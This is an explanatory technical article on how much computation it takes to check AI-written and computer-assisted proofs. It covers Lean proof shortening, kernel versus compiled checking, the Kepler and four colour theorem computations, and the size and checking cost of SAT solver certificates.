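Most AI-written proofs of competition and textbook problems do not take long to check, whatever their style. For *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) collected 81,660 attempts from three public provers, including many incorrect ones. Only 418 of the attempts, about 0.5%, reached the limit of 180 seconds per command.

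### Does shortening a proof make it faster?

Gu and colleagues tested this directly with ProofOptimizer, a language model with 7 billion parameters that rewrites Lean proofs to make them shorter. To get training data, they broke proof sketches into 518,000 small theorems, discarded the trivial ones, and had Goedel-Prover-V2 prove 145,000 of the rest. In each round of training, the model proposed four shorter versions of every proof. Lean rejected the invalid ones, and the model trained on the shortest valid one if it was at least 20% shorter than the original. They trained another version of the model with reinforcement learning, using the relative reduction in length as the reward.

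To shorten a new proof, the system first deletes tactics that have no effect. The model then writes many candidates, Lean checks them, and the shortest valid one becomes the starting point for the next round. Gu and colleagues ran six rounds with 64 candidates each and two rounds with 1,024 each. They timed elaboration and kernel checking together, excluding the time to load the library.

| | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
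|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 194 | 75 |
| Average length before | 334 tokens | 1,468 tokens |
| Average length after | 75 tokens | 811 tokens |
| Average reduction per proof | 87.9% | 57.2% |
| Proofs that became over 10% faster | 114 | 50 |
| Proofs that became over 50% faster | 56 | 22 |

Checking time fell much less than length did. On miniF2F, the typical proof lost most of its text, but 80 of the 194 proofs became at most 10% faster to check. The system also halved the length of Seed-Prover's proofs of IMO problems 3 and 4, but one became 25% faster to check and the other 81% faster.

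Some proofs became much slower to check, usually when the model replaced an efficient argument with a shorter brute-force one that used a tactic such as `interval_cases`, which goes through every value in a range. A target based on proof length does not penalize the added checking time.

Gu and colleagues then changed the target from length to heartbeats, Lean's machine-independent count of elaboration work. On miniF2F, the number of proofs that became over 10% faster rose from 114 to 138, and the number that became over 50% faster rose from 56 to 81. No proof became slower. The results were slightly longer than before but still far shorter than the originals. For anyone who wants cheaper checks, then, it is better to optimise for checking work directly than to use length as a stand-in. (*Compile to Compress*, despite its title, condenses Lean's error messages and not its proofs, so it offers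 no similar comparison.)

Shortening a proof also takes checking time, because Lean has to check all 2,432 candidates that the eight rounds produce. If an average candidate takes as long to check as the original, and the final version takes half as long, Lean would have to recheck the final version nearly 4,900 times to make up the time spent on candidates. A lemma in a popular library could be rechecked that often, but a proof that a gate checks once won't be. A shorter proof may still be worth having because people can read it more easily, and because a model that Gu and colleagues trained on shortened proofs scored about 2% higher on miniF2F than one trained on the originals.

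### The Riemann proof in a week

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was shortened more drastically than any other on record. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* counts 17,374,215 lines in the version that Alpöge released on 20 November 2026, an average of 99 per file.

Volunteers began by deleting what the proof did not need. One project, rh-trim, used automated tools to remove code that the final theorems never refer to. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, this could remove only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. The project also found that the final argument makes up 6.6% of the proof. Nearly all the rest builds the mathematical tools for that argument, many of which Mathlib lacked. A separate effort by the Lean community cut more, reducing the proof to 13.7 million lines by 26 November, according to Dehaye (2026) in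 *News from the front lines of AI disruption*.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof in a repository called *grh-lean*. Claude wrote all the Lean code, while Sernau and several colleagues gave direction and suggestions. The repository has a readable edition with about 300,000 lines of code (477,000 with comments and blank lines) and a compact edition with about 76,000 (113,000 in total).

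Sernau described the method only briefly. The team expanded the definitions until it had one long, flat proof, simplified that, and packed the result back into definitions. This exposed redundant steps in different files, which a file-by-file clean-up would miss. Some parts needed new mathematics, such as an argument that avoids a section related to Vandiver's conjecture, a problem in number theory.

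The headline reduction of 99.56% is based on all lines in the original but only the lines of code in the compact edition. If all lines are counted in both, the original is about 154 times as long as the compact edition.

Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a high-end machine rented from Amazon. The new version takes one to two hours on an ordinary machine with 12 cores and 24 GB of memory, or at most 24 core-hours, if Mathlib is already built. Jay does not give the number of cores in the larger machine. If it had 96, like the one used for the Fermat proof, the original took up to about 2,000 core-hours, nearly three times the earlier estimate of 700. The core-hours would then have fallen by a factor of 84 to 168, roughly as much as the source code shrank. With 700 core-hours, the factor would be 29 to 58, so each remaining line would take several times as long to compile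 as before.

Kernel time seems to have fallen less. Rubinstein ran `lake comparator --paranoid` on the compact edition, which took five hours to compare the statements and run six kernels. By the arena's figures, the same six kernels would need about two and a half hours to check all of Mathlib, which has more than 20 times as many lines. This comparison is rough because the cluster may be slow and the five hours may include other work, such as exporting the proof. The kernels also have to recheck the parts of Mathlib that the compact edition depends on. Even so, the compact edition's 113,000 lines of source evidently still require a lot of kernel checking.

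Neither Sernau nor Anthropic seems to have said what the shortening cost. At the Fermat project's rate of 460 output tokens per line, writing both editions would have taken about 270 million tokens, or $13,600 at $50 per million. This leaves out the cost of reading the original. At 5 cents per core-hour, the new version costs about $1 to build, compared with $35 to $100 for the old one, so the savings would cover the $13,600 after about 140 to 400 builds. That could happen, since dozens of people had compiled the original within a day of its release, but the main benefit is probably that mathematicians now have a version they can read.

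The real cost could be much lower. Jay quotes a developer, jychang, who was working on a separate shortened version and had finished about 70% of it, in 35,000 lines, when Anthropic's came out. jychang used a single agent running GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 ChatGPT plan. But a subscription price is a poor measure of the computation used, and the last 30% may have been the hardest.

Small edits have achieved little since then. The community adopted the readable edition and had merged more than 2,000 further changes by 27 November. Dehaye reports that the edition still had about 480,000 lines, and that the number of declarations the final theorem depends on had dropped by only 1.5%.

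### File size and kernel time

Export files let us compare the size of proof terms with the work of checking them. The table uses Lean Kernel Arena's results for the official kernel. The first five rows are large developments, and the rest are small performance tests.

| Export | Size | Arena time | Seconds per MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 863 MB | 2.45 minutes | 0.17 |
| Lean's basic library | 332 MB | 66.9 seconds | 0.20 |
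| con-leche | 669 MB | 3.6 minutes | 0.32 |
| Mathlib | 5.9 GB | 33.7 minutes | 0.34 |
| Navier–Stokes and Euler | 1.5 GB | 11.2 minutes | 0.45 |
| `grind-ring-5` | 9.9 MB | 2.18 seconds | 0.22 |
| `magma-list-pair-n7` | 0.60 MB | 1.71 seconds | 2.9 |
| `grind-field-kernel-cancel` | 2.3 MB | 25.8 seconds | 11 |
| `magma-list-pair-n21` | 0.60 MB | 18.6 seconds | 31 |
| `proj-applied-struct` | 0.11 MB | 14.0 seconds | 127 |

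Size is a decent guide to checking time for the large developments, with all five taking between 0.17 and 0.45 seconds per megabyte. They contain so many theorems that the slow ones average out. Claude wrote con-leche, and an AI probably wrote the Navier–Stokes proof, yet both are close to Mathlib in time per megabyte. Con-leche checked the Riemann proof at a similar rate, using about 0.20 thread-seconds per megabyte, compared with 0.17 seconds of arena time per megabyte for Mathlib. AI-written terms may be somewhat harder to check than human-written ones of the same size, but the difference is small compared with the variation among individual proofs.

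The small tests vary far more. The 2.3 MB file `grind-field-kernel-cancel` takes 25.8 seconds to check, about 33 times as long as the 0.8 seconds it would take at Mathlib's rate. Using `grind` doesn't explain this by itself, because `grind-ring-5` is checked faster per megabyte than Mathlib. The two `magma-list-pair` files are almost the same size and seem from their names to differ mainly in one number, but one takes 11 times as long as the other.

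These tests seem designed to strain checkers, so they don't show how common such proofs are, but the Riemann proof gives some indication. When Sutherland ran lean4lean on its 175,187 files, all but five passed with the default settings. Those five each reached the checker's step limit because of a calculation inside the kernel, and they passed once he raised the limit.

A gate therefore can't safely base its time limit on file size. Even a limit of ten times Mathlib's rate would reject the valid proof in `grind-field-kernel-cancel`.

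The right limit also depends on the checker. Con-leche uses half as many instructions as the official kernel on Mathlib but 7% more on `grind-field-kernel-cancel`. Nanobruijn uses about 40% as many as the official kernel on Mathlib but nearly three times as many on `grind-ring-5`. The most extreme case is `proj-applied-struct`, a 111-kilobyte file that takes the official kernel 14 seconds of arena time, while nano-lean accepts it in about a millisecond.

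## When does checking a proof cost as much as finding it?

Checking a proof takes as much time as finding it when the proof is a long calculation that the checker has to repeat. Proof assistants calculate far more slowly than ordinary programs, so checking can take longer than finding. For one set of inequalities in the proof of the Kepler conjecture, checking took roughly 500 times as many hours as the original program.

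### A short proof with a long calculation

The usual way to put a calculation into a proof is proof by reflection. The author writes a test that returns true or false, proves once that a result of true implies the theorem, and then lets the kernel run the test. Here is one for prime numbers:

```lean
import Mathlib

-- true if no number from 2 to k + 1 divides n
def noDivisor (n : Nat) : Nat → Bool
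  | 0 => true
  | k + 1 => n % (k + 2) != 0 && noDivisor n k

theorem prime_of_noDivisor (n k : Nat) (h1 : 2 ≤ n) (h2 : n < (k + 2) ^ 2)
    (h3 : noDivisor n k = true) : Nat.Prime n := by
  sorry -- proof omitted here

theorem prime_10007 : Nat.Prime 10007 :=
  prime_of_noDivisor 10007 99 (by norm_num) (by norm_num) (by decide +kernel)
```

The test divides *n* by every number from *k* + 1 down to 2. By the first theorem, *n* is prime if none of them divides it evenly and *n* is less than (*k* + 2)². This is true because a number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which the test would have found.

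The second theorem applies this to 10,007. It needs a proof that `noDivisor 10007 99` equals `true`, which the kernel confirms by doing 99 divisions. A step-by-step proof would contain 99 separate facts, such as that 10,007 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 100.

The proof term hardly grows with the number. For 10¹⁸ + 9, which is also prime, it would be only a few digits longer, but the kernel would have to do about a billion divisions. Every two extra digits in the number multiply the work by ten. Discovering that the number is prime by the same method also takes about a billion divisions, but a compiled program does them much faster than the kernel, so the cost ratio is below 1.

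Reflection also works on the output of other programs. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) compares two ways to use a solver's certificate. Replaying it step by step produces a proof term that grows with the certificate, whereas reflection treats the certificate as data and produces one short proof term.

### Lean's ways of running the test

Lean can run such a test in several ways, which differ in speed and in what the reader has to trust besides the kernel.

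| Tactic | What does the calculation | Speed | Extra trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| `decide` | The elaborator, then the kernel | Slowest, because it evaluates the test twice | None |
| `decide +kernel` | The kernel | One slow evaluation | None |
| `native_decide` | Compiled code | Often 100 to 1,000 times as fast as the kernel | Lean's compiler and runtime, and any replacement code |
| `bv_decide` | An external solver, then a compiled checker | Compiled speed, plus the solver's time | The compiled checker, but not the solver |

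`native_decide`, also written `decide +native`, compiles the test and runs it. According to the Lean FRO's documentation, if the result is true, Lean adds an axiom asserting it, and the kernel never does the calculation. `bv_decide` handles statements about fixed-width binary numbers, like those in a processor. It translates the statement into a problem for the solver and checks the solver's certificate.

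A library can tell the compiler to replace a definition with faster code, and nothing forces the replacement to give the same answers. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, complained that users were therefore trusting an unlimited set of extensions as well as the compiler. At the time, every compiled calculation relied on the same general axiom. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced a change that gives each calculation its own axiom, so a reader can at least see which results came from compiled code.

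An independent checker can't rerun these calculations, because it doesn't have Lean's compiler. The safe policy for a gate that accepts or rejects proofs is to allow only Lean's three standard axioms, and `comparator` can enforce this. The policy rules out `native_decide` and `bv_decide`, so the kernel has to do all the calculating.

A newer tactic, `cbv`, may make that easier. It evaluates an expression and produces a proof of the result without extra axioms. *Experimental `cbv` and `cbv_decide` tactic in nightly* (Różowski, 2026) gives an example in which `cbv` proves that the 200th term of a Fibonacci-like sequence is divisible by 3, while a direct kernel comparison of the two sides fails.

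### How slowly does the kernel calculate?

*Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (2026) gives the best direct comparison, timing the same files with `decide` and `native_decide`. *Two-Colour Zig-Zag Numberlink on Rectangles* (2026), about a puzzle in which players connect pairs of points on a grid, gives another example.

| Calculation | Kernel | Compiled code | Kernel time ÷ compiled time |
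|---|---|---|---|
| Small covering codes | 99.5 minutes | 24.0 seconds | 249 |
| Three larger covering codes | 77.1 minutes | 37.7 seconds | 123 |
| Lower bounds for small codes | 103.1 seconds | 57.1 seconds | 1.8 |
| One 6 × 6 puzzle window | Unfinished after 20 minutes | 3 seconds | Over 400 |

The covering-code times are for whole files, including work that is the same in both modes, so the times for the calculations alone probably differ by more than these factors. The lower-bound file barely speeds up, presumably because it contains little calculation.

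A proof checker can run out of memory before it runs out of time. Checking the three larger codes took 357 GiB with the kernel and 3.75 GiB with compiled code. *A Lean-Certified Proof of K_8(4, 2) = 23* (2026), a related result, needed 143 GiB for one file in kernel mode.

Some of the slowness comes from the particular kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *perf/church-numerals* test requires a checker to multiply 120 by 121 in both orders, representing each number n as a function applied n times. The official kernel takes 50 milliseconds, nanoda takes 22, and the fastest checkers take 2.

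### The four colour theorem

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to a long list of small pieces of map, called configurations, that a computer had to test. According to the blog post *the four color theorem* (2009), the computation took over 1,200 hours on a large computer of the time, but a laptop could now do it easily.

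A later paper, *The Four-Colour Theorem*, simplified the argument and reduced the list to 633 configurations. One part of the proof shows that every map that might need a fifth colour contains a configuration from the list. The paper writes this part formally enough that a computer can check it in a few minutes. The other part tests each configuration to show that it can't occur in a smallest counterexample.

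Georges Gonthier's formal proof of the four color theorem, completed in 2005 in the proof assistant Coq, used reflection to test configurations. Gonthier wrote the test as a program inside Coq, proved the program correct, and had Coq run it on the configurations. The proof term stays a reasonable size because it records the logical steps but not the calculation, so anyone who checks the proof has to run the tests again.

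The 1,200 hours can't be compared directly with a run in Coq, because both the computers and the proof had improved. But these improvements don't widen the gap between finding and checking. A faster computer speeds up both, and a shorter list of configurations means less work for the original program and for Coq.

### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the familiar pyramid stacking, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998 with large computations. Hales then led the Flyspeck project, which produced a formal proof in the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle.

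The original computations included nearly a thousand inequalities in up to six variables. To prove that a function is negative throughout a box of values, a program calculates an upper bound for it on the whole box. If the bound isn't negative, the program splits the box in two and repeats the test on each half. Tighter bounds reduce the number of boxes it has to check. On the interval from 1 to 2, for example, simple bounds place *x* − arctan *x* between −0.11 and 1.22, which doesn't show whether it is positive. Bounds that also use the function's derivatives place it between 0.108 and 0.927.

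*Formal Verification of Nonlinear Inequalities with Taylor Interval Approximations* (Solovyev and Hales, 2013) reports that the C++ program took about nine hours for all the inequalities. It estimates that the formal version would be 3,000 times slower and take more than four years on one computer, although 3,000 times nine hours is about three years.

The final check was faster than that. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that it took about 5,000 processor-hours on rented machines, and about 9,370 when repeated on other hardware. These are roughly 560 and 1,040 times the original nine hours, though the machines differed.

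An ordinary program had already found how to split the boxes, so the formal check didn't have to search, but it still had to calculate bounds on the resulting boxes. It did this without the processor's floating-point arithmetic, because HOL Light has to prove the result of every calculation, even a single addition, as a theorem.

The rest of the argument took much less time to check. HOL Light could check the main statement from its proof scripts in about five hours, taking the inequalities and one other computation as assumptions. Checking a recorded proof of a slightly weaker statement took about 40 minutes.

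The other computation went through two billion graphs to list all those that might correspond to a counterexample. Isabelle translated the verified enumeration program into the programming language ML and ran it in a few hours. As with `native_decide`, the reader has to trust the translation and the compiler. Hales and colleagues chose this method because producing the list by formal proof would have taken far too much time and memory.

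### Two recent Lean proofs

Mian and Siddique (2026) did all the calculations for *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* in Lean's kernel. A number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, as with 8, 9 and 72. The conjecture says that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. In such a triple, the first and last numbers would have to be odd, so it is enough to list the odd powerful numbers and look for pairs that differ by 2.

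A single kernel check of the numbers up to 10⁸ took 12.6 seconds. A check up to 10⁹ did not finish because the kernel keeps every intermediate expression in memory. Mian and Siddique therefore proved one general theorem about the test and ran the test separately on thousands of short intervals.

Their first version took 16 CPU-hours to reach 10¹². Most of that time went into repeating the same preliminary calculation for every interval. When they stored its results in a table, the same range took 40 minutes, about 24 times less. They then reached 10¹⁴ in 30 CPU-hours.

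There are about eight million odd powerful numbers below 10¹⁴, so the kernel spent about 13 milliseconds on each. An ordinary program can list that many numbers in seconds, and earlier searches without formal proofs reached 10²².

*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) gives a much larger example. The school method for multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices uses 27 multiplications, and Laderman found a method with 23 in 1976. Tomar proved that 22 are not enough when all the arithmetic is modulo 2, which also rules out 22-multiplication methods with integer coefficients. Each multiplication in a method uses a combination of entries of the first matrix. Tomar's programs listed every set of 22 combinations that satisfied several known constraints, counting sets related by symmetry as one. This left about 75 million sets, and an exhaustive search showed that none could be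 completed to a working method.

Tomar checked the result in Lean twice. The first version ran the largest checks with `native_decide` and used about 478,000 hours of virtual-processor time. The second ran everything in the kernel and used about 530,000 hours. Tomar found compiled checks to be 100 to 1,000 times faster than kernel checks, but the totals are close, partly because the second version replaced the largest enumeration with two that were together a tenth of its size.

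That can't be the whole explanation, because at the speeds Tomar gives for the compiled checkers, all the cases the paper counts for the first version would take only about 3,000 to 9,000 hours. Most of the 478,000 hours therefore probably went into other work, such as generating the certificates. If so, the compiled checks took much less computing time than the search, while the kernel-only build took about as much as the whole first computation.

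The first version depends on more than 4.3 million extra axioms, one for each compiled calculation. If the compiled code is out of date, Lean can accept a proof of a false statement. Tomar demonstrated this with a small test program whose compiled code came from an earlier version of its definition. The real project guarded against such a mismatch by recording a fingerprint of the compiled code with every batch.

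### When the ratio falls below 1

Suppose a compiled program does the search, the proof has to repeat a fraction *f* of its work, and the checker calculates *k* times more slowly. Then

cost ratio = 1 ÷ (*f* × *k*)

If the proof repeats all of the search's work, *f* is 1 and the ratio of search time to checking time is 1/*k*, or roughly 1/560 to 1/1,040 for Flyspeck's inequalities. If the kernel is 100 times slower than compiled code, checking is faster than the search only if the proof repeats less than 1% of the work. If the kernel is 1,000 times slower, the limit is 0.1%. With `native_decide`, *k* is close to 1, so checking should take no longer than the search.

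An AI prover's search also includes designing the test and proving it correct, so a modest calculation won't make checking cost as much as finding the proof. At the earlier price of 5 cents per core-hour, Mian and Siddique's 46 CPU-hours of checking cost $2.30. Tomar's kernel-only build costs about $26,500, nearly 1,000 times as much as building the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If a proof cost $10 to find, checking it costs the same amount when the check takes 200 core-hours.

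### When the search finds a witness

Checking a proof still takes less work than finding it when the search produces a witness, an object that is hard to find but quick to test. The simplest example is a factor of a large number, which can take an enormous search to find but only one division to check.

Prime numbers have witnesses too. For example, 5 is a witness for 10,007. Modulo 10,007, 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁶ is 1, but 5⁵⁰⁰³ and 5² are not. Because 10,006 = 2 × 5,003 and both factors are prime, this is possible only if 10,007 is prime. Computing each power takes at most about 20 multiplications. For 10¹⁸ + 9, such a proof, including proofs that the smaller factors are prime, needs at most tens of thousands of multiplications instead of a billion divisions. The hard part of finding the proof is factoring the number just below the prime, which the checker doesn't have to repeat.

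Polynomial identities work the same way. The expression *x*² + *y*² + *z*² − *xy* − *yz* − *zx* is never negative, because it equals half of (*x* − *y*)² + (*y* − *z*)² + (*z* − *x*)². Finding suitable squares can be difficult for a large polynomial, but you can check them just by expanding the brackets. `nlinarith` relies on this too.

A witness doesn't guarantee a fast check, as the covering codes show. One of them is a set of football pool bets on eight matches, each with three possible results, which guarantees that at least one bet has no more than one mistake. A randomised search in the 1980s found such a set with 486 bets. To confirm it, Lean goes through all 6,561 possible outcomes, and for each one a stored hint identifies a bet that is close enough. Although Lean doesn't have to search, checking this code and two smaller ones, with 9,477 outcomes altogether, still took the kernel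 77 minutes, or about half a second per outcome.

A proof that something doesn't exist is harder to shorten, because there is usually no single object to test. Tomar's theorem states that 23 multiplications are enough and 22 are not. To confirm that 23 are enough, Lean only has to expand Laderman's method and compare 729 coefficients, which takes about 17,000 small products. Showing that 22 are not enough took the kernel-only build half a million hours. A solver can produce a certificate that records why it ruled out each case, which saves the checker from searching, but the certificate can become enormous.

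## What does it cost to check proofs that fill terabytes?

Checking the largest certificates has taken from about a fifth of the solving time to nearly seven times the solving time. These certificates come from satisfiability (SAT) solvers, which take a formula whose variables are each true or false and look for values that make the formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to verify hardware, and mathematicians use them on problems with a finite but enormous number of cases.

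Anyone can test the values a solver finds, but a report that no suitable values exist gives them nothing to test, and it may be wrong. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found four solvers for related kinds of problem, including the widely used z3, that sometimes report "no solution" when one exists. A solver therefore needs to write a certificate, a record of its deductions that a simpler program can check.

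### One deduction in two formats

Philipp gives a formula with two variables and four clauses. A clause is a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold, and a solution must satisfy every clause.

```
1.  x or y
2.  x or not y
3.  not x or y
4.  not x or not y
```

No values of *x* and *y* satisfy all four. A certificate proves this by adding clauses that follow from the earlier ones until it reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy.

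The first clause it adds is "*x*". To test this step, the checker assumes that *x* is false. Clause 1 then forces *y* to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so *x* must be true. The next step adds the empty clause. With *x* true, clause 3 forces *y* to be true, which makes clause 4 false.

In DRAT, long the standard format, the certificate contains only the two added clauses. Here 1 stands for *x*, and 0 ends each line:

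```
1 0
0
```

The checker has to find the reasons itself. It looks for a clause with only one condition that could still hold, applies that condition, and repeats this until some clause fails. This is easy with four clauses, but one of the formulas discussed below has more than 400,000.

The LRAT format numbers the clauses and adds hints:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line gives clause 5 as "*x*", which follows from clauses 1 and 2, used in that order. The second gives clause 6 as empty, which follows from clauses 5, 3 and 4. With these hints, the checker no longer has to search. In an earlier format that introduced such hints, checking time is proportional to their length, according to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026).

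Both formats also let a step add a clause that doesn't follow from the formula, as long as this can't make a solvable formula unsolvable. Solvers use such steps for "without loss of generality" arguments, for example to fix which of two interchangeable groups a number belongs to. The checker has to compare the new clause with every clause it might conflict with, so these steps can take much longer to check.

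### Three problems

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether the positive integers can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that such a split exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

Schur number five is 160, the largest *n* for which the numbers from 1 to *n* can be coloured with five colours so that no solution of *a* + *b* = *c* has all three numbers in the same colour. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) reports that a solver can find such a colouring of the numbers up to 160 in under a minute, but proving that none exists for the numbers up to 161 took just over 14 CPU years.

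The empty hexagon problem is to find the smallest number of points in the plane, with no three on a line, that always include six forming a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Heule and Scheucher (2024) proved in *Happy Ending* that 30 points are enough. Some sets of 29 points contain no such hexagon.

The table gives times in CPU hours. For certificates without hints, the checking time used in the cost ratio includes both adding the hints and the final check.

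| Problem | Certificate | Solving | Adding hints | Final check | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, 2016 | Almost 200 TB, DRAT | 35,000 | None | 16,000 | 2.2 |
| Pythagorean triples, verified recheck | 175 TB, or 389 TB with hints | 12,200 | 20,900 | 62,600 | 0.15 |
| Schur number five | 0.88 PB DRAT, 2.18 PB LRAT (both compressed) | 123,000 | 180,000 | 137,000 | 0.39 |
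| Empty hexagon | 180 TB, LRAT | 17,300 | None (solver writes them) | At most about 17,300 | At least about 1 |

Solving and checking both run on ordinary processors here, so their hours are easier to compare than the chip time and core time of AI provers.

The first row's ratio of 2.2 depends on how the researchers divided the problem. They spent 21,900 hours splitting it into cases and 13,200 hours ruling the cases out. Deciding how to split the problem is pure search, and the checker repeats almost none of it. The check took 16,000 hours, longer than ruling out the cases.

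The second row comes from *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), which describes a recheck of the same result with a formally verified checker. The solving time apparently excludes the time spent splitting the problem into cases, since the recheck started from the existing cases. Adding the original 21,900 hours of splitting would raise the ratio from 0.15 to about 0.41, so checking the proof would still have taken more than twice as long as finding it.

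Each step in these certificates is easy to check. For Schur number five, the solver added 11 trillion clauses, and the final check averaged about 45 microseconds per clause. But the certificate is a log of the solver's search, so the checker must repeat most of the deductions that led to the contradiction, usually with a slower program. At the earlier price of 5 cents per core-hour, adding the hints and checking them would cost about $16,000.

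### Getting the hints from the solver

For Schur number five, the solver wrote its proof in the DRAT format, and a program called DRAT-trim added the hints. DRAT-trim can work backwards from the empty clause, keeping only the clauses that the contradiction depends on and searching for the reasons behind each one. Discarding the other clauses is called trimming. The conversion took 20.5 CPU years, longer than solving the problem.

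Much of that work was unnecessary in principle, because a solver already has the information needed to justify a clause when it derives it. The solver CaDiCaL has been able to write LRAT directly since version 1.7.0. If the Schur certificate had come with hints, the final check would have taken 15.6 CPU years, about 11% longer than solving. Writing the hints would have taken the solver some extra time and made the file larger. For the hexagon problem, Heule and Scheucher estimate that hints made the certificate 2.3 times as large.

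The fastest solver does not always take the least time once certificates must also be produced and checked. Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025) report that CaDiCaL solves problems more slowly than Kissat, another leading solver, but takes much less time in total to produce and check certificates.

### Checking without storing the certificate

With hints available immediately, a checker can start before the solver has finished. Heule and Scheucher sent CaDiCaL's output straight to cake_lpr, a formally verified checker running on another core. It kept up with the solver and finished at the same time, so they didn't have to store 180 TB. They report only a combined total of 17,300 CPU hours for solving and checking. The checker can't have used much more than that on its own core, and the table's estimate is based on this limit.

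Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number*, repeated the computation on different hardware in 25,876.5 CPU hours. Their main contribution was a Lean proof that the formula correctly represents the geometry problem. The proof took about 300 hours of human work and exposed a small error in the original argument. They checked the certificates with cake_lpr rather than Lean, and added the result to Lean as an axiom.

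SAtRes' *TACAS'26* (2026) announced a similar real-time checking method for solvers that run across many machines and handle a series of related problems.

The disadvantage is that no certificate remains afterwards, so a sceptical reader has to solve the whole problem again. Keeping a certificate of this size is also hard. Heule and colleagues compressed their DRAT files to 14 TB, which was still too large to share, so they published 68 GB of data describing the cases. Rebuilding the certificate from that data takes about 13,000 CPU hours and checking it takes 16,000, which together is 83% of the original solving time. The download link for this smaller archive was dead by August 2026, according to *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*.

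A gate would have the same difficulty with certificates sent from elsewhere. The compressed LRAT certificate for Schur number five would take about 200 days to transfer over a connection of one gigabit per second. Running the solver at the gate, or placing the gate beside the machines that run it, would be more practical, but whoever runs the gate may then also have to pay for the search.

### Splitting and deleting

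All three projects split their problem into many cases, a method called cube-and-conquer. Each case has its own certificate, so thousands of processors can solve the cases and check the certificates in parallel. One more certificate has to show that the cases cover every possibility, which usually takes little computation. For the hexagon problem, a solver did this in 12 CPU seconds for 312,418 cases.

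Splitting a problem into cases can also reduce the total work. On an easier problem about 24 points, Heule and Scheucher expected a solver to take about 1,000 CPU hours without splitting. It took 231 CPU hours with 7,393 cases, but 607 with 312,418 cases, because the solver repeats some work in every case.

Certificates also mark when the checker can delete a clause that later steps won't use, which saves a lot of memory. In one 491 GB certificate, the checker never needed more than 0.2% of the added clauses at once. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* reports that removing the gaps left by deleted clauses cut the memory for checking this certificate in Lean from 23 GB to 3.7 GB but increased processor time by 45%.

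### How much does a verified checker add?

A verified checker comes with a proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution. The proof for cake_lpr extends down to the machine code. The same paper compares several checkers on two certificates about Ramsey numbers, which concern patterns that must appear in large enough networks.

| Checker | Verified? | 276 MB certificate | 58.7 GB certificate |
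|---|---|---|---|
| lrat_isa | Yes | 0.7 seconds | Not reported |
| lrat-check | No | 2.8 seconds | 10.5 minutes |
| cake_lpr | Yes | 8.3 seconds | 43 minutes |
| lrat-catcher, which produces a Lean theorem | Yes | 13.1 seconds | 52 minutes |

Solving the larger problem took 294 minutes, about 28 times as long as checking its certificate with lrat-check but less than 6 times as long as with lrat-catcher. Verified checkers need not be slow, though, since the fastest program on the smaller certificate was a verified one, helped somewhat by a more compact binary version of the file.

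The tool lrat-catcher uses the same checker as Lean's `bv_decide` tactic. In its largest test, it checked 174 TB of hexagon certificates while a solver produced them. Checking took an estimated 21% of the solving time. The run did not produce a Lean theorem, because an early version of the tool recorded the results as axioms that contradict one another. Fixing this would mean solving the problem again, because nobody stored the certificates.

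Five smaller projects did produce theorems. In four of them, solving took between 1.6 and 3.7 times as long as importing the result into Lean. Importing took a nearly constant 140 to 150 CPU seconds per gigabyte, so the ratio depended mainly on how fast the solver wrote its certificate. The solver wrote about 17 GB per hour of CPU time where the ratio was 1.6, and about 6 GB where it was 3.7.

The exception was a problem about the Keller graph, which took 51 CPU hours to solve and 199 to import. One part of the certificate, which justifies ignoring symmetric cases, took 180 of the import hours, probably largely because it relies on the "without loss of generality" steps described earlier. Without that part, the ratio of solving time to import time would have been about 2.7 instead of 0.25.

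All these imports run compiled code, so a gate that allows only Lean's standard axioms would reject them. Mathlib's older command `lrat_proof` avoids compiled code by replaying the certificate inside the kernel, but it ran out of memory on a 63 MB certificate.

### Competition limits and AI-tuned solvers

Solver competitions allow more time for checking than for solving. In 2025 the SAT Competition gave solvers 5,000 seconds per problem and checking tools 45,000, nine times as long. Entrants could choose among three verified checking systems. For 2026, the competition's *Submission Instructions* kept the 5,000-second limit for solvers, and its *Output Format* required certificates from every solver in the main track. A related competition for formulas with arithmetic constraints, run on machines at CRIL, a French research laboratory, allowed one hour for solving and five for checking, and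 initially limited certificates to 100 GB. Typical checks may be much faster than these limits, but the organisers evidently don't assume that checking will be quicker than solving.

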